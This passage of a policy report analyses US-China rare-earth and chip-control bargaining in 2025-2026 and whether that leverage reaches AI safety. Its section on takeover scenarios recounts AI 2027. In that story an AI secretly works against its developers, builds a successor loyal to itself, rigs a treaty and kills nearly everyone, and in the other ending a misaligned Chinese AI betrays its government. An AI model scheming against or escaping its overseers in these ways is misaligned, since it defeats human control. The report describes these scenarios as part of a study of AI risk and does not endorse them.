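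The delay may have been Beijing's largest gain from the truce. BIS officials had orders to avoid tough moves against China in the summer of 2025, and the truce discouraged new controls after that. But the connection is hard to prove, because Nvidia also wanted to sell to these data centres and governments in the region wanted to host them. Congress was less willing to wait, and on 12 January 2026 the House passed a bill to let BIS regulate remote access directly (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*).

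### Summits and short extensions

Trump and Xi met in May, September and November. After each of the first two meetings, the truce held while the two governments put pressure on each other in smaller ways.

On 31 May BIS issued guidance confirming that a November 2023 licence requirement for advanced chips still applied to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, wherever they were, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Some companies had wondered whether the requirement had lapsed when BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. The guidance tightened the controls in practice, but BIS could present it as a clarification rather than a new restriction.

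In June China blacklisted ten American firms, including the rare-earth companies MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which are both central to Washington's plan for replacing Chinese magnets. The choice of targets is more informative than the timing, which doesn't show that China was replying to the guidance.

Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, announced the first extension of the truce, from 10 November to 10 January 2027, after meeting China's vice premier, He Lifeng, on 23 September. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026), Bessent said they had discussed whether they could do "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things", but he did not promise to finish one by January.

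The New York Times described the arrangement as one in which Washington suspends tariffs and restrictions while China keeps supplying rare earths, according to Prokerala's *US, China extend trade truce to January 10 ahead of Trump-Xi meet* (2026). That comes close to successful leverage, since American restraint continues only as long as the supply does. But American tariffs gave Washington leverage too. China was also holding back its own countermeasures to avoid higher American duties, and the two governments agreed in September to discuss cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods, The Straits Times reported.

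China did not deliver everything Washington expected. By November it was on track to buy the soybeans it had promised for 2026 but had bought only a fraction of the other farm goods. Rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025, according to a Reuters analysis carried by AsiaOne. Magnet exports to the United States were back near their 2024 average by late 2025, so much of the shortfall may be in heavy metals such as yttrium and dysprosium.

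A year after the White House announced the "de facto removal" of China's mineral controls, Trump was still asking Xi to ease them. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, told Reuters that Beijing had learned to keep its promises "step by step". If China supplied everything at once, it would have less to withhold when Washington next tightened its controls.

### What expires, and when

On 9 November 2026, MOFCOM extended the suspension of its October 2025 controls to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April 2025 controls stayed in force.

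On the American side, BIS had to act to keep the Affiliates Rule suspended. The original notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended the rule only until 9 November 2026, and without an extension it would have returned the next day. BIS extended the suspension to 10 January. Washington's second decision to suspend the rule was a stronger concession than simply failing to reinstate it would have been.

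Press reports conflicted over when the second Chinese extension, which covered gallium, germanium and antimony, would end. The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) gave two end dates in the same article, "through 2027" and 27 January. The ministry's own notice confirms the January date, suspending the ban from 28 November 2026 to 27 January 2027, as Xinhua's *商务部：《关于加强相关两用物项对美国出口管制的公告》第二款暂停实施* (2026) shows.

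The same notice relaxes China's stricter checks on graphite and its ban on superhard materials. But it keeps the ban on sales to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

| Date | What happens without a further decision |
|---|---|
| 10 January 2027 | China's October 2025 controls and the US Affiliates Rule return |
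| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close on the US data-centre rule |
| 27 January 2027 | China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for US buyers returns |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the new US limit need a licence |

The first truce ran for a year, and the latest extensions run for two months. Shorter terms make it harder for companies to plan and give both governments more frequent chances to threaten each other. The governments probably won't agree on the next extension until the Group of 20 leaders' meeting in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year.

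### The rule on overseas data centres

On 16 November, as Trump set off for China, BIS released a 132-page rule on remote access to AI chips. It took effect on 19 November, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen. BIS used its existing power over hardware rather than trying to regulate renting itself. Anyone who exports or transfers an advanced American chip now needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that provides "significant compute" to Chinese companies.

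The requirement applies in every country and covers companies headquartered in China, Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo, as well as subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that it also covers later changes of use. A data centre that bought its chips for local customers may need a licence to rent them to a Chinese developer later.

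BIS set the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance, its measure of computing power. A chip's score is the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, H200 and H800 can each do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

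DeepSeek trained its V3 model on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, or about 32.4 million units, which is 2.7 times the limit. The reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1 used 512 H800s, or about 8.1 million units, and would have fallen below it. A Chinese company that already had a good base model could therefore still rent, without a licence, enough chips to teach it to reason. The limit applies to the number and power of the chips, not to how long they run, so a customer below it can use them for as long as it likes.

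BIS counts "linked data centers" together, so companies can't avoid the limit by spreading work across sites that share resources as a single system. Unlinked sites would presumably count separately. That would help a company run a finished model, since a small group of chips can answer each request, but it would be much less useful for training a large model, when the chips have to exchange data constantly. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on both the limit and how BIS adds up computing power across sites.

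The second part of the rule requires exporters to get a licence before shipping advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement as long as the exporter files monthly reports, according to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). An American cloud company can therefore keep building in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor. BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and further licence rules.

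BIS exempted recommendation systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. This could spare Chinese companies a good deal of disruption, because such systems need many chips. The exemption applies only to access used exclusively for such systems and carries reporting requirements, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The same chips could also train a language model, so the exemption relies on BIS being able to find out what customers run.

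The rule loosened American policy in one respect by formally removing most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including Biden's control on exporting the parameters of powerful closed models. BIS had never enforced those provisions, so removing them changed little in practice.

### Why Washington acted before a summit

Domestic pressure is the best explanation for the timing. Reuters described the Commerce Department as scrambling to show that it was cracking down, after reports that it had ignored chip smuggling and failed to stop Chinese companies from using overseas data centres. The week before, Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his relationship with an executive at an Nvidia customer, a Singapore company under scrutiny for possibly diverting chips to China. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to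 that scandal. Nvidia has since reinstated Huang.

Officials had been working on the idea for much longer. A few days before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the department was finishing a rule the industry had expected for some time. The scandal probably explains why the rule came out in November, but not why the government wanted it.

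Another possibility is that Trump wanted something to bargain with. Reuters noted that he often announces or threatens technology restrictions before meeting Xi, and in 2025 Washington imposed and withdrew curbs on chip-design software within about five weeks. If the data-centre rule was also meant for bargaining, Trump did not use it in Shenzhen. The rule took effect on schedule, and China's official account of the meeting did not mention chip controls. BIS can still change the rule after the comment period, which closes nine days after the truce is due to expire.

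Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, according to BIS's announcement (BIS, 2026). An expert at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Bessent runs the Treasury and has led the trade talks with He Lifeng. The Commerce Department had surprised other agencies with some of its curbs in May 2025, but in 2026 the Treasury, which had a large stake in the truce, helped write the new restriction. Treasury officials may have expected Beijing to hold back, or thought that leaving the gap open would hurt Trump more at home than a quarrel with Xi would.

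The rule strains the understanding Levin described, that Washington would not single out Chinese entities for new controls during the truce. American officials can reply that the rule covers every country under an arms embargo and only extends existing limits to rented chips. That would convince few people in Beijing, since Chinese AI companies are the rule's obvious target.

### Beijing's response so far

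MOFCOM responded on 17 November by accusing Washington of departing from the consensus between the two presidents and saying China would take countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported that the foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and promised "necessary" steps. Neither ministry said what China would do.

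A week later MOFCOM extended its suspension of the ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the US. Hong Kong's Now Finance, in *中國延長對美出口關鍵礦產禁令暫停期* (2026), pointed out that Beijing had imposed the ban in December 2024 to retaliate for Biden's expanded chip controls. In November 2026 Beijing could easily have retaliated for a new chip control by letting the suspension lapse, which would have restored the ban automatically within days, but it chose not to.

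McGuire predicted that Beijing would answer each major American control by threatening supplies. China announced its October 2025 controls ten days after the Affiliates Rule, but in 2026 it was extending relief eight days after the data-centre rule, which counts against the prediction. Some who called the truce mutual deterrence would also have expected Washington to hold back, but it went ahead with the data-centre rule.

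But Beijing may only be waiting. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, so the rule will not threaten most existing arrangements until 17 February. By then both Chinese suspensions will have come up for renewal. Xi could use the January deadlines to ask for generous licensing, a higher limit or a longer grace period, and any of these concessions would attract less attention in Washington than withdrawing the rule.

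China could also retaliate without announcing it. MOFCOM still licenses exports of seven rare earths under the April 2025 rules and can review American applications more slowly. Because shipments are already low, outsiders would need several months of customs figures, broken down by metal and destination, to notice a deliberate slowdown.

Chinese officials may think the truce is worth more than a fight over rented chips. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist, told Reuters that the Communist Party's goal was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". Dan Wang of Eurasia Group thought China had gained strategic space from the year's summits, including an easing of the technology embargo. The November rule reverses part of that easing, though Washington did not change the H200 policy.

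### New mines and magnet plants

Washington has tried to shorten the time American companies would need to replace Chinese supplies. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which owns the Mountain Pass mine in California. It also guaranteed the company at least $110 a kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium for ten years. If the market price falls to $70, the government pays the other $40. Chinese producers can therefore no longer drive MP out of business by cutting prices, which had been one of the main risks for investors in a competitor.

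MP plans to open a second magnet plant in 2028 and raise its capacity to 10,000 tonnes a year. China shipped about 620 tonnes of magnets a month to the United States in 2024, or roughly 7,400 tonnes a year. On paper, one American company could replace all those direct imports by the end of the decade. MP's output would do much less for carmakers in Germany or Japan, whose products Americans also buy. China exported about 58,000 tonnes of magnets worldwide in 2024, nearly six times MP's planned capacity.

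Heavy rare earths are a harder problem. The price guarantee doesn't cover dysprosium and terbium, whose export China has controlled since April 2025. The Australian company Lynas began producing separated dysprosium in Malaysia in May 2025 and terbium the following month, and MP aimed to start separating heavy rare earths in 2026, but these efforts are still small. Without dysprosium, a magnet plant can still make magnets for many ordinary uses, but not the magnets that MOFCOM's licensing was most likely to delay.

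The government also supported USA Rare Earth, which is building a magnet plant in Oklahoma. In January 2026 the Commerce Department signed a preliminary agreement to take a stake in the company. Five months later China blacklisted both USA Rare Earth and MP Materials. The blacklisting could delay their plants if it keeps them from buying Chinese machinery or materials.

A stockpile can help sooner than a factory. In February 2026 Trump announced Project Vault, a reserve of critical minerals for American manufacturers, with a $10 billion loan from the government's Export-Import Bank. The reserve is hard to fill because buyers can't easily store months of dysprosium while China limits how much they can import, and large purchases from the few other suppliers would raise the price for everyone else.

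Most forecasts put independence from China several years away, and the IEA expects China to still dominate refining in 2035. The United States could protect its weapons makers and some of its carmakers well before then, because they need only a small part of world output.

### How the threat has changed

In the p × c × T model, the chance of a cutoff (p), the monthly damage it would do (c) and the time until substitutes arrive (T) all seem to have changed less during 2026 than the political harm of giving in.

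T has started to fall, mainly for ordinary magnets. New plants won't reduce it much before 2028, and it may fall even more slowly for heavy rare earths. The damage per month, c, is harder to judge. Companies have had more than a year to redesign products and find other suppliers, so a new cutoff should surprise fewer of them. But low shipments have made it hard to stockpile the scarcest metals.

Washington probably finds Beijing's threats a little less credible now, because Beijing promised countermeasures against the data-centre rule and then extended relief. That could change quickly if China lets its suspensions lapse in January.

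Concessions have also become harder for Washington to make. In 2025 Trump could suspend the Affiliates Rule without much public attention. After the Nvidia scandal, with both parties in Congress pressing for tougher controls, leaving the overseas data centres alone would have hurt him politically. In the earlier invented example, the target expected to lose 60 from a cutoff and gave up a policy worth 30. If that policy came to be worth 70, the target would refuse to give it up even though the threat was just as strong. This may explain the November rule better than any weakening of China's hold on magnets.

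The extension of the Affiliates Rule's suspension fits the same explanation. The rule had little to do with the scandal and few voters had heard of it, so Trump could keep it suspended at little political risk. If plants outside China open on schedule, Beijing's threat will be weaker after 2028, which gives it a reason to press for what it wants most before then.

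## Whether the leverage reaches AI safety and development

In 2025 Beijing bargained with Washington over exports of chips, chip-design software and goods for the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. It is less clear whether its leverage extended to what AI American companies build and how carefully they do so. Trump and Xi discussed AI safety at each of their three summits in 2026, while the same officials negotiated over trade and minerals. There is no public evidence that either government exchanged concessions on AI safety for concessions on trade or minerals.

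### The four parts of frontier AI policy

Frontier AI policy covers who may buy advanced chips, what developers may train and release, which safety rules they must follow, and what agreements governments make with each other. Beijing could in principle make demands about any of these.

| Part of policy | Known Chinese demand | Backed by minerals or market access? |
|---|---|---|
| Who may buy chips | Suspend the Affiliates Rule; loosen other export controls | Yes for the Affiliates Rule, unclear for the rest |
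| What developers may train and release | None | No |
| Which safety rules bind them | None | No |
| What governments agree with each other | Xi urged human control of AI | No known link |

Even on chips, Beijing got only part of what it wanted. After the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy and credited Trump with a "very firm line", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

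Beijing has less leverage over AI developers than over carmakers or Nvidia. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, so they have no sales there to lose. Rare-earth controls could affect their model training only indirectly, by disrupting the supply of chips and chipmaking machines.

China's October 2025 controls came closest to reaching American AI research, because officials could have learned about some projects from licence applications and attached conditions to the licences. But MOFCOM suspended the rules without announcing any condition on what American companies could train.

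Trump signed his voluntary safety accord with the leading AI companies on 29 September 2026, four days after Xi left Washington. The summit may have encouraged him, but Xi is not known to have asked for the accord. Public concern about catastrophic risks was already growing before Xi arrived, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

### What the summits produced

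Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). A research centre at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai was more positive, and thought the meeting had helped move AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two countries.

The most concrete result of the year was a proposal from Washington. On 20 September, Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and suggested that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent described it as a communication channel, not a treaty. The report by China's state news agency, which China Daily carried as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), covered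 the AI talks in one sentence and did not mention the proposal.

Beijing accepted the idea within a week. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents among the results of Xi's visit. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's own list at length. The two governments' accounts of the 2026 summits agree more closely on AI than on minerals.

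| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Rare earths, May | China will address shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium | Follow-up statements leave the promise out |
| AI talks, September | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", meeting again by November | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", meeting again in November |
| Incidents, September | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |
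| Rare earths, September | Work continues on returning shipments to "appropriate levels" | The two sides extend the results of the Kuala Lumpur talks; rare earths not named |

The May comparison comes from S&P Global (2026). Both governments put the incident channel in writing, so there is little doubt that they agreed to it. The American claims about rare earths are weaker evidence of a Chinese promise, because Beijing did not repeat them.

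The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Trump prefers the new term because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. Xinhua kept writing "AI". The difference would matter if the governments used the two terms to decide which incidents to report, but neither has published a definition.

Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet does not explain what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what each government would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by mid-November neither government had said who would staff the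 channel or what would happen after an alert.

The channel's usefulness will depend on those details. Suppose an American company loses control of an AI agent, which then breaks into a Chinese bank. A quick warning could help the bank and keep Beijing from mistaking the accident for an attack. But it would also reveal to a rival that the company's safeguards had failed. Without an agreed threshold, officials could easily persuade themselves that the incident was too small to report.

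On 10 November, Bessent described a slightly broader plan, saying he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue did not commit either country to slow its AI development.

After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told NBC that they both favoured at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what those would be. The same day he said he opposed strong AI regulation and would not allow it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry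 out major military actions on its own.

Both men spoke in television interviews, which are a weaker basis for an agreement than September's written statements. China's foreign ministry reported that the leaders had agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", but gave no details. According to AsiaOne, the ministry's account omitted the trade truce, rare earths and chip controls. It is unclear whether officials held a separate AI session in November or treated the leaders' conversation as the exchange they had promised.

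The military commitment, if Beijing confirms it, would extend one from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had already restricted exports of gallium, germanium and some other minerals, but neither government is known to have linked those restrictions to the agreement. Rare-earth licensing began five months later, so it cannot explain why either side agreed.

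### What Beijing wants from AI governance

Xi told Trump in September that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" and make it serve people's well-being. His government has used similar language since October 2023, when it published its Global AI Governance Initiative. The initiative calls for testing AI systems according to their risk and for giving every country an equal say in the rules. It also objects to countries forming exclusive groups to hold back others' AI or using coercive measures to disrupt the supply chain. This objection is plainly a complaint about American export controls, so Beijing's idea of good AI governance includes access to chips.

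In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, and Beijing suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. Chinese officials have presented open models as something developing countries can share in. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI while negotiating with Washington.

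The Trump administration rejects the international part of this programme. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan reports that Washington has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. If Beijing wanted to use minerals to change American policy on AI governance, support for a new international body would be an obvious demand. There is no sign that Beijing made mineral supplies depend on such support, and American officials have not softened their position.

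Beijing may have had better uses for its leverage than AI safety. Suspending the Affiliates Rule helped Chinese companies immediately, whereas a new international organisation would take years to have any benefit. Demanding strict safety rules would also be awkward, because Washington could ask for the same rules to cover DeepSeek and Moonshot. Chinese leaders may want AI to stay under human control and still prefer to set the rules for Chinese companies themselves.

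### Safety talks and requests for chips

At the first US-China government talks on AI safety, held in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese delegation complained to Biden's officials about American restrictions on China's AI industry, including chip controls. But it is not known to have offered any particular safety measure in return for chips.

In September 2026 the United States tried to keep export controls separate from AI safety. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the New York talks had excluded controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them. Stanciuc describes those controls as what Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. Beijing still agreed to the incident channel a few days later, which is evidence that it had not made cooperation on safety conditional on access to better chips.

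The November summit also suggests that Beijing was not using safety talks to get chips. Washington's new rule on overseas data centres took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, and Beijing had already threatened countermeasures. Xi would have had good reason to refuse a safety agreement that week if he were trading it for chips, but if Bessent's account is right, he still agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions.

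Neither government has published a full record of the talks, so the two sides could have privately exchanged concessions on trade and AI as one package. Bessent and He Lifeng led the negotiations on both, and the September summit that produced the incident channel also extended the truce. Still, the incident channel is hard to count as a concession to Beijing, because Washington proposed it and gave up very little by agreeing to it.

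Keeping chips out of the talks also left Washington with less to offer in return for safety commitments that China found burdensome. Washington could have offered, for example, to loosen some chip controls if Beijing accepted inspections of China's largest AI training runs. Critics would have objected that Chinese companies could keep the chips even if Beijing later stopped cooperating.

### Whether control of chips is control of AI

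Some people would consider the division into four parts misleading. Developers need chips to train and run models, so a government that can influence chip sales can influence how fast AI advances. On this view, Beijing did not need to make a separate demand about training or safety, because any loosening of the chip rules would help Chinese developers catch up.

The argument is strongest for Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which have been short of chips. If Beijing's leverage delayed the American rule on rented chips, it may have let Chinese developers train models they otherwise could not have.

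This would affect American developers by shrinking their lead. Suppose an American company is seven months ahead of its closest Chinese competitor and wants to spend three months on extra safety tests before training its next model. It would still be four months ahead afterwards. If chips imported by China had cut the lead to three months, the same tests would use up all of it, and the company might skip some. Beijing could therefore affect safety practice in California indirectly.

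Some evidence suggests that executives think this way. In September 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would slow its development as a precaution, but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a "significant national security risk". ABC News reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman also slowed his company's work that month and wrote that competitive pressure did not justify recklessness. Both announcements came before Xi's visit, and neither man is known to have cited rare earths or a Chinese demand.

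The slowdowns support the view that American companies still made their own decisions about training and safety. They also show that fear of China did not stop two leading companies from slowing down, though it may have limited how much they were willing to slow. As with DeepSeek, that fear influences American companies without Beijing demanding anything. Chinese companies can worry Amodei by making good models, whether or not Beijing controls rare-earth magnets.

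The administration drew a different lesson from the competition. Bessent argued in November that American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Trump had told reporters in September that "whoever wins with AI wins". Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but valued AI too much as a source of power to act together aggressively. None of these explanations depends on a Chinese threat to restrict mineral exports.

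The effect of chip concessions on the American lead depends on which chips Chinese developers used. Bessent described a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200, so the decision to allow its sale has probably had little effect so far. Rented chips may have mattered more, because Chinese companies could use them for the 18 months it took Washington to replace the AI Diffusion Rule. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much computing power they rented in that time or what they trained with it.

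## How AI takeover scenarios portray China

Takeover scenarios are detailed stories in which advanced AI escapes human control or nearly does. In the best-known one, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), China races, steals, considers war and signs a treaty, but never restricts a mineral export. No government is known to have traded minerals for limits on AI in reality either. Millions of people have read the story, including Vice President JD Vance, according to Rodriguez and Cox.

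### What China does in AI 2027

"AI 2027", a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, follows two fictional companies, America's OpenBrain and China's DeepCent, invented to avoid singling out real ones. In mid-2026 China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power, and DeepCent is six months behind OpenBrain. China's leader gathers the country's AI companies into a national project and sends most new chips to one heavily guarded site. Some Chinese officials talk of blockading or invading Taiwan to end the West's chip advantage. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2, a model that has tripled the pace of OpenBrain's algorithm research. The US president orders cyberattacks in return, but they do little damage.

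By August DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain, with half its computing power. Washington tightens its chip controls. Beijing seeks an arms control treaty without success, while its officials discuss another theft or a move against Taiwan.

In September OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest model, Agent-4, is secretly working against them. A committee of executives and officials must decide in October whether to keep using it. Those who want to carry on argue that the evidence is inconclusive and that America could lose its lead over China if it pauses. The story then branches into two endings.

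In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4 instead of people. In November China's leader offers "unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause treaty", partly because Chinese researchers have convinced him that the AI is dangerous. The American president refuses because his side is winning. In 2029 the two countries sign a peace deal that their AI systems have rigged, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone.

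In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds models whose reasoning people can check. It loses its lead as a result, so the president gives it most of its American rivals' computing power. China wants a mutual slowdown and considers war if it can't get one. The two governments reach no agreement in December, and Washington tightens its chip controls again. In mid-2028 the two countries' AI systems negotiate a treaty. China's AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend, and it secretly betrays its government. Around 2030 it helps bring down Communist Party rule.

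China affects the October vote only because it is two months behind. Beijing makes no threat or offer that the committee has to answer, and its major concession comes a month too late to affect the vote. Trade between countries plays almost no part in the story, as its vocabulary shows.

| Term | Where it appears in AI 2027 |
|---|---|
| Rare earths, tariffs, sanctions, market access | Nowhere |
| Minerals | A note, printed twice, on robots mining the seabed |
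| Trade, in the sense of commerce | Only between people and an economy of robots |
| Export controls | Always American limits on chips |
| Supply chain | A note on American attempts to disrupt chip deliveries to China's main AI site |
| Chinese concessions | One offer, in November 2027, with no details |

Before the scenario's slowdown ending, Washington tightens its chip controls in August 2027 and again in December, and Beijing does not restrict any exports in response. In 2025, China responded to the Affiliates Rule within ten days. But it extended relief after the US data-centre rule of November 2026, so Beijing's restraint in the scenario is not implausible.

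### Two strategic arguments and a plan

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, often comes up alongside AI 2027, though it is more a strategic argument than a takeover story. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects China to steal American models unless the laboratories become far more secure, and to build power plants and data centres quickly once it takes AI seriously. He wants America to have a comfortable lead so that it can slow down for safety at the critical moment. He proposes that Washington offer Beijing a share of AI's peaceful benefits in return for accepting limits, but only once Beijing can see that it will lose.

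*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025, portrays China as better able to stop America. Its main idea is "mutual assured AI malfunction", which means that rivals will sabotage any country's attempt to dominate the world with AI, first with spies and cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. A mineral cutoff would be a milder, reversible way to apply the same kind of pressure.

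*AI 2040* centres on a bargain with China. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published it in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI far better than people at every mental task, from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan calls for a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries would advance slowly under checks. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls the plan a wish list. According to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained*, *AI 2040* also sketches a Plan B, in which America sabotages China.

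| Work | What China can do | When its choices matter | Main economic tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, race ending | Steal a model, race, offer concessions | After the October vote, when Washington refuses | American chip controls |
| AI 2027, slowdown ending | Race, threaten war, sign a treaty | In the talks of 2027 and 2028 | American chip controls |
| Situational Awareness | Steal models, build quickly, accept a deal | Once America's lead is clear | Chips; a share of AI's benefits |
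| Superintelligence Strategy | Sabotage a rival's project | When a rival tries to dominate | Chip controls; chip factories outside Taiwan |
| AI 2040 | Agree to a verified slowdown | Before 2030 | Limits on AI in return for limits on AI |

### How race models work

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a simple game-theory model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of skill and chooses how much care to take. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest score for skill minus care wins, and a less careful winner is more likely to cause a disaster. The more teams would hate to see a rival win, the bigger the risks they take.

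A small table can show the problem if each of the two countries can only race or slow down. The numbers are invented, and Washington's result is listed first.

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| America races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Washington does better by racing whatever China does, because it gets 4 rather than 3 if China slows down and 1 rather than 0 if China races. Beijing faces the same choice, so both race and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by slowing down together.

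Threats and rewards could give both governments a reason to keep the agreement. If Beijing would cut off magnets when America raced while China slowed, racing alone might bring Washington 2 instead of 4, less than the 3 it would get from keeping the agreement. Washington has less to threaten Beijing with, because it already withholds its best chips, but it could promise some of them as a reward. If the reward were worth 2 to Beijing, keeping the agreement would bring China 5, more than the 4 it would get from racing alone.

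Both governments racing is still a stable outcome, because a government that expects its rival to race gets a payoff of 1 by racing too and 0 by slowing down. Bargaining power from magnets can hold an agreement together, but it can't replace inspections, because each government must first believe that the other will slow down.

Simple models also assume that everyone knows who is ahead. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that AI is much harder to count than missiles, so two governments could each believe they were winning. They also warn of a security dilemma, in which each country's precautions frighten the other into taking more. In their view, China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, a model that starts with both countries committed to racing leaves out the best chance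 of avoiding a race.

### A simulated bargain over chips

*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) had language models negotiate over the American chip controls of October 2022. Thirteen agents represented the affected parties, including the US and Chinese governments, Nvidia, Chinese chipmakers and AI companies, TSMC, and the foreign firms that make chip machinery. Each agent received a file on its party's past behaviour, its aims and what it would refuse to accept. The agents ran on two Chinese open models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B.

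In one experiment, agents spent ten rounds trying to persuade each other to expand, loosen or keep the controls. They rarely changed position, doing so 1 time in 370 with DeepSeek and 13 times in 390 with Qwen. The agents for companies on both sides favored looser controls from the start. The agent for China's government was content to keep the controls because they gave the government a reason to make China self-sufficient.

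In another, the agents could propose joint projects, which others could accept, reject or amend. They formed 77 coalitions in six rounds, none with both an American and a Chinese party. Western agents planned factories and packaging lines together, while Chinese agents set up funds for domestic chips.

Le and colleagues then told every agent to include a rival in its proposals. This time, 37 of the 72 coalitions included rivals. The agents agreed to permit a class of weaker chips under mutual inspection and to exempt older types. They traded market access for an end to retaliation, and computing power for safety measures. None of the deals gave China the most advanced chips.

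These terms look much like the real truce of 2025, in which Washington suspended a rule and withheld Blackwell chips. Both models' training data ends around 2024, so they were probably not reproducing the truce. But Le and colleagues attribute the cross-border deals to the instruction they gave the agents and don't present them as a finding about the two countries. The experiment shows that the agents could come up with plausible bargains when told to, but it provides little evidence about whether governments would want them.

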